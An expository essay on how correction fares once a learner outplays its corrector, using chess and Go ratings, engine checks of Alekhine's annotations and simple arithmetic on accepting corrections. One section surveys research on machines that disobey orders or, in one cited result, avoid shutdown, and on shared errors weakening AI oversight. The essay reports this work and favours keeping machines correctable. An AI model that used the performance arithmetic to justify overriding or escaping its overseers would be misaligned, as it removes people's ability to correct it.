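# When a learner surpasses its corrector: evidence from chess and Go

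## How strength and mistakes are measured in chess and Go

Chess and Go players improve largely through correction. A teacher, a stronger friend or a computer program judges a move wrong and usually proposes a better one. The corrector is normally stronger than the learner. In both games, however, programs that people had built and criticised became stronger than every human player, and many of the human judgements on their moves are still on record. Chess and Go therefore offer evidence about what happens to correction once the learner has overtaken the corrector.

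Suppose a chess teacher reviews a pupil's games every week for ten years. In the first year, nearly every correction is right. By the fifth year the pupil wins half the games between them, and by the tenth she wins almost all. The teacher still marks some of her moves as mistakes. A few of them are, since strong players make mistakes too, but others are good moves whose point the teacher has missed. She will play worse than she could if she obeys every correction, but ignoring them all would leave some errors that the teacher could have fixed. When do the corrections start to do her more harm than good, and how could she tell which ones to follow?

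It is easier to study learners who surpass their correctors in chess and Go than in medicine or management, where nobody knows exactly how much better the pupil has become or whether a disputed decision was right. Chess and Go ratings measure the difference in strength. Players also record their moves, so a much stronger player, nowadays a machine, can return to a position from 1950 and check a judgement made about it. The positions worth checking are those where the learner and corrector prefer different moves, because a correction changes nothing when they agree.

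### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, is a number for playing strength that comes entirely from results. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. After the game A's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual score and E.

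If A is rated 100 points higher, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and A's expected score E is 1/1.562, or 0.64. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, about 0.91. At 800 points, the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games, for example from two draws. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

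The International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a printed table instead of the formula, though the formula closely approximates it, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. In the current table (FIDE, 2023), the stronger player's expected score is 0.64 at a gap of 100 points, 0.92 at 400 and 1.0 above 735. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found that weaker players score a few percentage points more than the formula predicts, and attributed this to uncertainty in the ratings. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, also found that results from 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's table. FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024. The formula's expected scores are accurate to within a few hundredths, which is enough for most of what follows.

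Regan and colleagues put the chess ratings of regular club players between 1200 and 1800, those of masters at 2200 and above, and those of grandmasters at about 2500 and above. When they wrote, fewer than fifty people were rated above 2700.

### How an engine evaluates a position

Because a correction concerns one move and a rating describes whole games, researchers judge single moves with an engine, a program that plays and evaluates positions.

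An engine combines search and evaluation. The search works through the available moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for some number of half-moves, or plies (a ply is one player's turn). The evaluation is a function that assigns a number to a position without looking further ahead. A classical chess search evaluates the positions at the ends of its lines and carries the numbers back to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for it. The engine then chooses the move with the highest number. Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand, as rules that assigned values to features such as a knight or an exposed king. In today's leading engines, the evaluation is a neural network that has learned from enormous numbers of positions.

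The four most important engines here are Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero, AlphaGo and KataGo. Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program that combines very fast search with a small learned evaluation. Leela Chess Zero, also open source, examines far fewer positions with a much larger network. Before any search, the network gives every move a probability, called the policy prior, which directs the search towards likely moves. Leela was Stockfish's opponent in most of the championship finals that Stockfish was winning around the release of version 16. AlphaGo was a Go program made by the London company DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how one network proposed moves, another predicted the winner, and a search used both. KataGo, first released by David Wu in 2019, is a free Go program that volunteers continue to train and Go players now use for analysis. AlphaGo first learned from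 expert human games, while Leela and KataGo learned almost entirely from self-play.

Chess engines measure an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A value of +100, usually written +1.00, means White's advantage is worth about as much as an extra pawn in an otherwise level game. The scale varies between engines. Regan and colleagues found that Stockfish's values were about one and a half times as large as those of most other engines for the same positions.

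A centipawn is also worth different amounts at different times. For games between people, the same researchers fitted the average score of the player to move with the curve

0.9837/(1 + 1.03457 · e^(−0.0078v)),

where v is Stockfish's value in centipawns from that player's side. At v = 0 the curve gives 0.48, and at v = −100 it gives 0.30. Throwing away a pawn in a level position therefore costs about 0.18 of a point. Between +400 and +300 the curve only drops from 0.94 to 0.89, so the same pawn costs about 0.05. (The value at zero is slightly under one half because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. In games between engines this effect disappears.) The players' ratings shift the curve too. An advantage of 150 rating points roughly made up for a deficit of one pawn on Stockfish's scale.

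Go engines mostly report a win rate, the estimated probability that a player will win from the position. KataGo also forecasts the final margin in points, since a game of Go ends with a count of points. A player who is 40 points ahead may give away five of them and keep a win rate of 99%, while losing one point near the end of a close game can drop the win rate from 90% to 10%. Whether a move counts as a serious mistake can therefore depend on which number the critic uses. Both estimates are for play at about the engine's own level from there on, and an amateur with a 90% position will lose much more often than one time in ten.

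### From evaluations to mistakes

A move's error is the value of the position after the engine's preferred move minus its value after the move played. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) gives an invented example. White's position is worth +0.57 pawns if White plays a quiet knight move. White instead captures a pawn with check, and after the forced reply the position is worth −2.20, so the error is 2.77 pawns. A player's average error per move is the mean of these errors over many positions, counting zero for every move that matches the engine's.

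Regan and Haworth applied this to tournament games from 2006 to 2009 in which both players had ratings close to the same round number. They evaluated the moves with Rybka 3, then among the strongest engines, at a fixed search depth. They left out the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also scaled down errors in unbalanced positions, because in many events the same players' average error rose by 60 to 70% once they were half a pawn ahead.

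| Elo rating of both players | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average error per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

On average, a club player loses 0.08 pawns more per move than one of the fifty best players in the world. Even the players rated 2700 chose a different move from the engine's first choice more than 40% of the time, mostly losing little or nothing by it. Players of very different strength therefore often disagree about the best move, but most of these disagreements hardly matter.

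Long before these measures existed, human annotators marked chess moves with symbols. In written comments on a game, "!" marks a good move, "!!" a brilliant one, "?" a mistake and "??" a blunder, typically one that loses the game or a piece. "!?" marks a move the annotator finds interesting, and "?!" one they find dubious. The symbols have no agreed thresholds. One annotator may give a "?" to a move that an engine rates a tenth of a pawn below the best, while another may reserve it for moves that lose. Go commentators rely more on prose and on diagrams of the line they would have preferred. A researcher who checks old annotations with an engine has to decide how many centipawns or percentage points make a mistake, and the count of wrong corrections depends on that decision.

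### When machines passed the best people

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. One short match did not settle whether computers were stronger than the best players, and in 2002 and 2003 the leading players still drew matches against commercial programs. The computers' superiority became clear in the mid-2000s, when the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5½ to ½ in 2005 and Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 in late 2006.

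Programs took ten years longer to surpass the best human players at Go than at chess, but then improved faster. Until 2015 the best Go programs played at amateur level. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017, and that May it beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0. The gap has since widened enough that the Korean professional Shin Jinseo's 2026 match against KataGo was a handicap match.

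Current ratings of chess engines come from volunteer groups that play programs against each other in thousands of games. One group, CCRL (2026), ranked Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792 in its list for fast games of 16 May 2026, with Leela at 3703. In February, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, had rated the newer Stockfish 18 at only 3612. The newer version is not weaker; the two groups use different opponents, hardware and time limits, and an Elo number has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, therefore advises looking at several lists. The numbers differ even more in Go. When KataGo's developer, lightvector, explained in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* how the project selects its strongest reliably rated network, that network was rated near 13,227 in KataGo's own pool.

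The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. That is 730 to 910 points below the two engine lists, and by the formula Carlsen would score between half a point and one and a half points in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because people and engines hardly ever play each other in serious games. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, now several generations old, could play level with the human champion on an ordinary four-core processor while using a thousandth of the time.

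### The engine as a fallible referee

Regan and Haworth describe the ideal engine for their purpose as a "relatively omniscient" guide. The word "relatively" is needed because stronger engines keep appearing. In CCRL's list, Rybka 4.1, a later version of the engine they used, is rated 580 points below Stockfish 17.1. By the formula, it would score three or four points in a hundred games against Stockfish 17.1. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

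Engines can evaluate the same position very differently. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko gave ten engine versions a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca, each with a search depth of 12 plies. The values ranged from +0.20 to −0.35, so the engines disagreed about which side stood better. Two successive versions of one program, Deep Shredder, gave −0.35 and 0.00. The full range is about ten times the average error per move of a 2700 player. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because an engine that is too optimistic about a position will often be too optimistic about both of the moves it is comparing, and the bias cancels. Still, a difference of 0.10 between two moves is weak evidence that one is better.

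An engine's judgments are much more reliable when averaged over many moves. Guid and Bratko ranked fourteen world champions by average error, first with the engine Crafty, whose rating was only about 2620, and then with the much stronger Rybka 3. The two rankings were nearly the same, with Capablanca first and Wilhelm Steinitz last, and the order barely changed when Crafty searched only a few plies deep. Capablanca's place is partly due to his preference for simple positions. A weak engine can rank players stronger than itself because its errors average out over thousands of moves, but they can't average out when it corrects a single move.

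Strong engines also misjudge some positions, and searching longer does not always correct the error. KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page offers a network for the small 9×9 board, trained partly on large collections of positions that the main networks had significantly misjudged. Stockfish's developers removed a secondary network in version 19 partly because it had done poorly in certain positions.

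Endgame tables are the only perfect standard for judging chess positions, and they cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. Programmers build a table for a given set of pieces by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards to determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost. The tables can therefore show whether an old annotation of such a position is right or wrong, but full-sized Go has no equivalent.

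Everywhere else, the best available evidence is agreement between sources that would not make the same mistakes. If an engine from 2011 and a much stronger one from 2026 both score a move far below the best alternative, a quirk of either engine is unlikely to be the reason. If they differ, the later engine is more likely to be right, but it can still be wrong. Two current engines can be less independent than they appear. Stockfish's developers train its evaluation on positions scored by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish may repeat Leela's errors.

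Game results provide a check that does not depend on anyone's evaluation. One game proves little, because a player rated 150 points higher than the opponent can lose a pawn and still score evenly. To compare two disputed moves, equal opponents can play several hundred games from the position after each one. The results show which move scores better, at least for players of that strength.

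## When accepting a correction helps and when it harms

Playing a position out several hundred times can settle one disputed move, but a learner usually has to accept or reject a correction long before anyone has done that, so it needs a policy for deciding. Whether a policy helps depends on how often the learner and the corrector are each right, and in the simplest case we can work this out with a few lines of arithmetic.

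### Accepting every correction

Take only positions with a single best move. The learner finds it with probability p and the corrector with probability q, and for now assume that the two succeed or fail independently. In a share q(1 − p) of positions the corrector has the best move and the learner does not, so the correction helps. In a share p(1 − q) the learner had the best move and the correction spoils it. If both find the best move there is no correction, and if both miss it, exchanging one wrong move for another changes nothing in this simple count. Accepting everything therefore changes the learner's accuracy by

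q(1 − p) − p(1 − q) = q − p.

A learner who always plays the corrector's move plays exactly as well as the corrector, so accepting every correction makes the learner's play worse as soon as p exceeds q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, 100 positions produce on average 7 good corrections and 27 bad ones, and a learner who accepts them all drops from 90 correct moves to 70.

This result holds even without independence. Each party's accuracy includes the positions that both get right, and these cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. For example, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models, on subjects ranging from cultural facts to deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. Committees of three people answered 62.5% correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the people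 were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model was right on 15.5%. The difference of 2.8 points equals the gap in accuracy.

### Accepting only some corrections

Few learners obey everything. Suppose a filter accepts a share t of the good corrections and a share f of the bad ones. The learner's accuracy then changes by t·q(1 − p) − f·p(1 − q), which is positive only if

t/f > p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

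The left side measures how well the filter separates good corrections from bad ones. The right side is the number of bad corrections for every good one. Take a corrector with q = 0.7 and a fairly good filter, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, so that t/f is 4.5. (These values are invented; the next section reports measured error rates for grandmasters' notes.)

| Learner's accuracy p | Good corrections per 100 positions | Bad corrections per 100 positions | Required t/f | Change from accepting all | Change with the filter |
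|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +14.7 |
| 0.80 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 | −10.0 | +7.8 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 3.9 | −20.0 | +0.9 |
| 0.97 | 2.1 | 29.1 | 13.9 | −27.0 | −3.9 |

The filter lets the learner keep benefiting from a corrector it has already surpassed, but only until the learner's accuracy reaches about 0.913. At 0.97, using the filter loses the learner 3.9 correct moves in every 100 positions. This happens because the learner no longer makes most of the mistakes the corrector could have fixed, while bad corrections keep coming at nearly the same rate, even though neither the filter nor the corrector has become worse. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease with a test that worked well for a common one. A filter that once helped a learner can therefore harm it later, even if the corrections look the same.

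Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved an equivalent condition for yes-or-no decisions. When the machine is more accurate than the person and the combined decision differs from the machine's only where the person disagrees, the combination beats both only if the accepted overrides are right more often than wrong. They then looked at seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and made a final decision. In these studies, the machine is the learner, and the clinician is both corrector and filter.

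Their counts are enough to calculate t and f. In a study of heart tracings, clinicians stood by 86% of their good corrections and 59% of their bad ones, a ratio of about 1.5. The machine was right on 70% of cases and the clinicians alone on 59%, so the clinicians needed a ratio of 2.1 to match the machine, and the final decisions were right only 66% of the time. In a study of ulcerative colitis, the clinicians were worse at telling their good corrections from their bad ones, with a ratio of about 1.2. But they were more accurate than the machine to begin with (83% against 80%), so they needed a ratio of only 0.8, and the final decisions were right 84% of the time. Across all seven studies, the combination was more accurate than both the clinicians and the machine only where the clinicians had started out more accurate than the machine.

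The pattern also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the machine, but fell 0.54 short of the machine where the machine was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the more accurate party is also better at judging whom to trust. That may be true, but the colitis and heart studies show that this result can occur even when the stronger clinicians are worse at judging their own corrections.

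### Unequal stakes and several good moves

Counting right and wrong moves treats all mistakes as equally serious. Let G be the average value that a good correction gains and L the average value that a bad one loses. The required ratio is then L/G times the old one. For the learner at p = 0.97, the filter with t/f = 4.5 breaks even only if a good correction gains, on average, about 3.1 times as much as a bad one loses.

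In chess, by contrast, a strong learner probably stands to lose more from a weak corrector's bad suggestions than to gain from the good ones. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) models a player as having a resolution, the smallest difference in value between the two best moves that the player can detect. Experts notice subtle differences, while beginners may miss one worth a pawn or more. A strong learner's remaining errors should therefore be mostly small, whereas a weak corrector will sometimes propose a move that loses a pawn. But *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) examines a position in which Stockfish rates the best move at +19 centipawns and the second best at −58, with no immediate reason for the difference. A corrector who happens to understand such a position can save a strong player from a sizable error.

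The blanket rule carries over to centipawns without trouble: a learner who accepts everything exchanges its own average error for the corrector's. On Regan and Haworth's figures, a 2700 player who obeyed a 2400 player would lose about 0.018 pawns per move. (This is approximate, because the two groups made their errors in different positions.)

Many positions have several good moves. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used endgame tables to label every legal move in positions with at most six pieces. They found many positions in which only one move kept the win or the draw, and many in which only one move lost it. The earlier formulas still hold if p and q now stand for the probability of choosing any good move. However, a corrector who replaces one good move with another has wrongly judged the first to be a mistake, yet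 accepting the correction does no harm unless the learner does not know how to continue from the new position. A high count of mistaken corrections can therefore overstate the harm of accepting them.

### Correctors who speak only when confident

A corrector who is weaker than the learner could try to stay useful by offering corrections only when sure. This helps, but less than the corrector's confidence suggests.

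Suppose a corrector speaks only in positions where it is 95% confident, and it is right in 95% of them. The learner finds the best move in 97% of the same positions, and its errors are independent of the corrector's. In 1,000 such positions, accepting every correction would fix about 28.5 mistakes (0.95 × 0.03) and replace about 48.5 best moves with worse ones (0.05 × 0.97). When exactly one of the two is right, the corrector is right only 37% of the time. Its 95% confidence was accurate across all the positions, but the learner's disagreement is evidence that the corrector is wrong.

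Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a general version for yes-or-no questions. Each party states a calibrated probability, meaning that events to which it assigns 70% happen 70% of the time, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. If the rule is never less accurate than the *worst* party in any situation, it must essentially always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party both fail this test. The only exception is when a calibrated party assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, in which case following it is safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors. In chess, missing a forced checkmate would be such an error.

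The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that pooling by confidence usually fails. Pooling often works between equals. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which two people saw two brief displays, decided privately which one contained a patch of higher contrast, and discussed the answer when they disagreed. Pairs with similar sensitivity to the contrast beat their better member, but pairs with very different sensitivity did not. In the paper's model, each person communicates the strength of an impression divided by its noisiness, and the partner cannot separate the two. The pair's sensitivity is then the sum of the members' sensitivities divided by √2, which is lower than the better member's when the weaker one has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

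### Shared errors

Unlike the blanket rule, the filter's condition depends on whether the learner and corrector err independently. If they tend to fail in the same positions, the corrector is least reliable where the learner needs help. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 as before, but the corrector finds the best move in only 40% of the positions that the learner gets wrong, there are 4 good corrections per 100 positions instead of 7, and 24 bad ones instead of 27. Accepting everything still loses 20 points, but the required ratio rises from 3.9 to 6, and the filter that gained 0.9 points now loses 1.2.

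Chess errors do cluster in this way. Anderson and colleagues studied 24.6 million decisions from online games and 880,000 from tournaments. They measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that spoil the result. Increasing that share by 0.2 raised the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. Players rated 2700 erred more often when 90% of the legal moves were mistakes than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. A weaker corrector will therefore often err in the same positions as the learner. But they also found a few common endgame positions in which stronger players erred more often than weaker ones, and there a weaker corrector's advice could help.

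A person and a machine share fewer errors than two people or two machines do. In an image-recognition study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlation between two judges' confidence scores at about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. Even the smaller overlap limits how often one can correct the other. In the data of Shi and colleagues, people were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. Good corrections were therefore available on 12.7% of the questions, compared with about 21.7% if the errors had been independent. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, and even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better party alone.

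Replacing the human corrector with another machine may increase the overlap between the learner's errors and the corrector's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Shared errors are also hard to notice, because when the learner and corrector make the same mistake, they agree and nothing gets corrected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) breaks the frequency of such false agreement into each model's error rate and the overlap between their errors. In its tests, judging claims from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. This reduction came entirely from fewer errors, as the remaining ones overlapped at least as much as before. Scattered and shared errors also have different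 effects on a learner trained on corrections, as a later section explains.

### A corrector with nothing to add

In the limiting case, the corrector knows nothing that the learner does not. Let x stand for everything the learner has worked out about a position. The learner plays the move with the highest expected value given x, and the corrector proposes a different move, c. If the proposal carries no information beyond x, hearing it does not change the expected value of any move, so c is still no better in expectation than the learner's own choice. This holds for each correction separately, so no filter for choosing which corrections to accept can raise the expected value of the learner's play.

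Anyone who wants to keep a weaker corrector therefore has to show what it knows that the learner doesn't. Overall accuracy can't show this, because a weaker player may have calculated a line that the stronger player overlooked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical test of whether an expert's predictions still help to forecast the outcome after controlling for the information available to an algorithm, and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whom to admit to hospital. A chess version would take positions that look alike to the learner and check whether the learner's moves do worse in those where the corrector objects.

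The argument also assumes that the learner has made full use of what it knows. Real players seldom have, so a correction can help by making them think again. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a language model that solved 71.7% of a set of mathematics competition problems revised its answers after reading criticism from a model that solved only 40.0%, and its score rose to 75.0%. Adopting the weaker model's answers would have lowered its score to 40.0%. The gain equals two problems in sixty, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it shows a benefit of correction that the accept-or-reject arithmetic leaves out. A later section describes what happened in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), when a strong and a weaker chess program were paired as a team and something had to choose between their moves.

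### Obedience to a fallible person

In chess, the learner and the corrector both know what counts as success. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that has to learn this from the person who corrects it. The two share a goal, and how well an action serves it depends on several features, such as speed or cost. Only the person knows how much each feature matters. At every step the person orders an action, and the machine may obey or do something else.

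The person orders each action with probability proportional to e^(value/β), so worse mistakes are rarer. The person nearly always orders the best action when β is near zero, and orders almost at random when β is very large. The machine treats the orders as evidence about what the person wants, estimates the weights of the features, and takes the action that is best by that estimate.

Milli and colleagues call a machine's expected gain over plain obedience its autonomy advantage. They proved that a machine with a correct model of the person and the best possible estimate of the person's wishes never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that strict obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. The estimating machine averages out the person's mistakes over many orders instead of copying them, so in the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best action. When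 the person is less reliable, the machine can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it also needs longer to learn from the person's orders.

These theorems assume that the machine has the right model of the person, and the effect of a wrong model depends on which part is wrong. Misjudging β, the person's reliability, does no harm if the machine uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed orders would have been most probable. The mistake scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. It can affect the theoretically optimal machine, which combines the orders with its prior beliefs and uses β to determine how much it relies on each.

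Missing features are more serious. Suppose a cleaning robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. When its owner tells it to stop vacuuming at midnight, it can only interpret the order as a mistake. In the simulations, machines that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than plain obedience. Machines with superfluous features erred towards obedience but still did better than plain obedience. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its estimate of what the owner wants, based on that order alone, would lead it to carry out the order. With an adequate model, it nearly always should. If it doesn't, the machine keeps obeying. They advise aiming for machines that choose when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

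### Doubting skill and doubting aims

The cleaning robot may be excellent at cleaning, but its owner doubts whether it is pursuing the right goal. Similarly, in Go, a critic who counts points and a program that maximises its win rate can disagree about a safe move, and a better search would not resolve the disagreement. The calculations with p and q assume that both parties agree on what a good move is.

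*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a machine unsure of what a person wants can do better by deferring to them. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person decide. Suppose it estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the person always decides correctly, asking first is worth 9, because they block the action whenever it would do harm. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, asking is still worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.8. Acting without asking is better only when the person errs more than about 36% of the time. But if the chance of the bad outcome is one in a thousand, the person has to be right about 99.5% of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

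The filter condition with unequal stakes applies here too, because a rare correction that saves 50 can outweigh several that waste 10 each. One weakness in the case for deference is that the machine's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes surer of its aims, whether or not it has good reason to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes not defer. Their example is a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone. They also found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the value it produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

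Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a programming error in the machine's model of what people value can remove its incentive to accept correction. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify. The incentive can also weaken when the machine has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that the best joint strategy in that case sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, even though the person is perfectly rational.

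The strongest reason for a learner to defer to its corrector, even when deferring makes it perform worse, is that a learner with the wrong aims will also judge corrections by those aims. It will reject the corrections that would have fixed its aims, and its confidence in rejecting them is no evidence that it is right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues that if designers specify a machine's goals badly and the machine can prevent people from changing it or switching it off, the mistake becomes permanent. A designer who fears this may reasonably give up some performance to keep the machine correctable.

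The loss from deferring need not be the full p − q, because a learner can defer about aims and still choose her own moves. For example, a coach can tell a player that a draw is enough to win the tournament and leave every move to her. This works as long as the coach can tell doubts about her goal from doubts about her moves, but a move that serves the wrong goal can look the same as a good move whose point the coach has missed.

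## Grandmasters' published notes checked by engine

The last section's arithmetic used invented values for how often a corrector is right. Annotated chess books contain thousands of real corrections by strong players that anyone with an engine can now check. Some of the most detailed checks are of notes by Alexander Alekhine, who became world champion in 1927. Alekhine finished third in the New York tournament of 1924 and then annotated the games for the tournament book. He was correcting players of roughly his own strength, including Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, who had finished ahead of him.

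Kingston compared Alekhine's notes with Rybka 3's analysis in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, a supplement to the tournament book. Kingston also wrote a second supplement with the same title, which covers *My Best Games of Chess 1908–1937*, Alekhine's selection of his own games.

### How the check worked

Kingston had Rybka analyse the New York games and the lines in Alekhine's notes without a time limit, then listed the differences from the notes that he considered significant. He ignored differences of about half a pawn or less and changes in opening theory since 1924. He included overlooked tactical blows, missed moves that would have turned a loss into a draw or a win, moves wrongly called good or bad, and misjudged positions. He also added some lines that were merely stronger or more interesting than Alekhine's. Half a pawn is about nine times the average error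 per move of a 2700 player, so this cutoff excludes most of the small errors that make up a strong player's remaining weaknesses.

Engines of that period were least reliable in endgames, where one side can be well ahead in material and still unable to win. Kingston therefore consulted Stephen Dowd, an endgame expert who composes chess problems, and used exact tables for positions with six pieces or fewer. In several lines of game 15, for example, White reaches a rook endgame two pawns ahead, but the tables show a draw.

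Long engine searches also kept some of Alekhine's sound notes from being counted as mistakes. In game 53, Rybka first indicated errors at several points, but its analysis came to match his as it searched deeper. Some of the notes still listed as mistakes may also be correct, since even the later Rybka 4.1 is far weaker than today's engines, and Kingston warns that his own list may contain errors.

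### From games to corrections

Kingston found that Alekhine's judgement held up much more often than not, but he found something to comment on in 76 of the 110 games. For games 34, 36, 38, 42, 46 and 60 he makes a single point and calls it minor, but in sixteen games he found what he calls howlers or comparable errors.

These rates are per game and cannot be converted into an error rate per correction, because nobody has counted the notes that were right. Kingston lists what was wrong and leaves out the games in which he found nothing to change. If every game contained ten judgements that an engine could check, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance would have to be about 11% for 34 of 110 games to contain no errors. With thirty judgements per game, it would be under 4%. Both figures are only illustrations, because some of the 76 entries report no mistake and others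 report half a dozen.

A better study would check every "?" and "!" in a book against an engine, including those in the clean games, and count how often the two agree. None of the checks described here does this. Such a study would need a fixed threshold for what counts as a mistake, which annotators never had. The Australian master C.J.S. Purdy, quoted by the chess historian Edward Winter, feared that students get a false picture because writers condemn extremely slight errors.

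Even a proper error rate for Alekhine's corrections would apply only to the players he was correcting, because the share of bad corrections rises with the learner's accuracy. Masters in 1924 made many mistakes, so the rate would be lower for them than for more accurate players.

Kingston had checked other famous players' books in a similar way and judged Alekhine's notes about as accurate as those of Lasker, Max Euwe, Miguel Najdorf, David Bronstein and Jan Timman, and more accurate than those of Savielly Tartakower and Reuben Fine. He found only Mikhail Botvinnik and Bobby Fischer markedly more accurate. In the supplement to *My Best Games*, however, Kingston says that Alekhine did no worse than a group that includes Botvinnik. Both rankings are impressions without published counts.

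The grandmaster Gregory Serper, writing as Gserper in *How To Learn From Chess Masters' Mistakes*, similarly thinks that practically every other game Alekhine annotated has at least one clear mistake. He attributes this to how much Alekhine wrote. This too is an impression, but two of Serper's examples, from games 2 and 3 of the New York book, concern notes that Kingston also found faulty.

### Two corrections in detail

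In chess notation, "24...Qg5" means that Black's 24th move put the queen on the square g5. The three dots mark a move by Black, and the other pieces are K for king, R for rook, B for bishop and N for knight.

Alekhine played this move himself, with Black, against the English master Fred Yates in game 2. He was two pawns ahead, but his king had little cover, and White's queen and rook were lined up against the bishop in front of it. Alekhine brought his queen back from deep in White's half of the board to g5, where it blocked the line of attack, and went on to win.

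In the book he criticised the move and recommended the bishop move 24...Bf6 instead. He considered only one reply, a knight move that attacks the black queen, but Kingston found a better one. White moves the queen one square, to h3, and threatens to trap the black queen with the knight and both rooks. Black can avoid this only by allowing a draw. In one line, a white rook attacks the black queen, the queen moves away, the rook attacks it again, and the queen has to return to its previous square. These moves can repeat until the players agree to a draw.

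Rybka rated 24...Qg5 as the best move, so Alekhine had played the right move during the game and then recommended a worse one in his notes, when he had time to reflect. Against perfect play, the recommended move may have been only slightly worse, because White later missed a chance to reach a nearly level position in the game. But it would have let White force a draw in a game that Alekhine won.

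Alekhine's notes to Game 5, which Tartakower won against Efim Bogoljubow, contain a different sort of error. The players had reached a rook ending, and Alekhine was sure that Bogoljubow, with Black, lost it by playing 46...Rg1. Kingston's analysis suggests that Black could still have drawn five moves later. At move 51, with three pawns against four, Bogoljubow moved his rook to f1 and lost. Rybka's analysis indicates that moving it to the neighbouring square, e1, would have held the draw against the two replies the engine ranked as most important. Alekhine did not mention this possibility.

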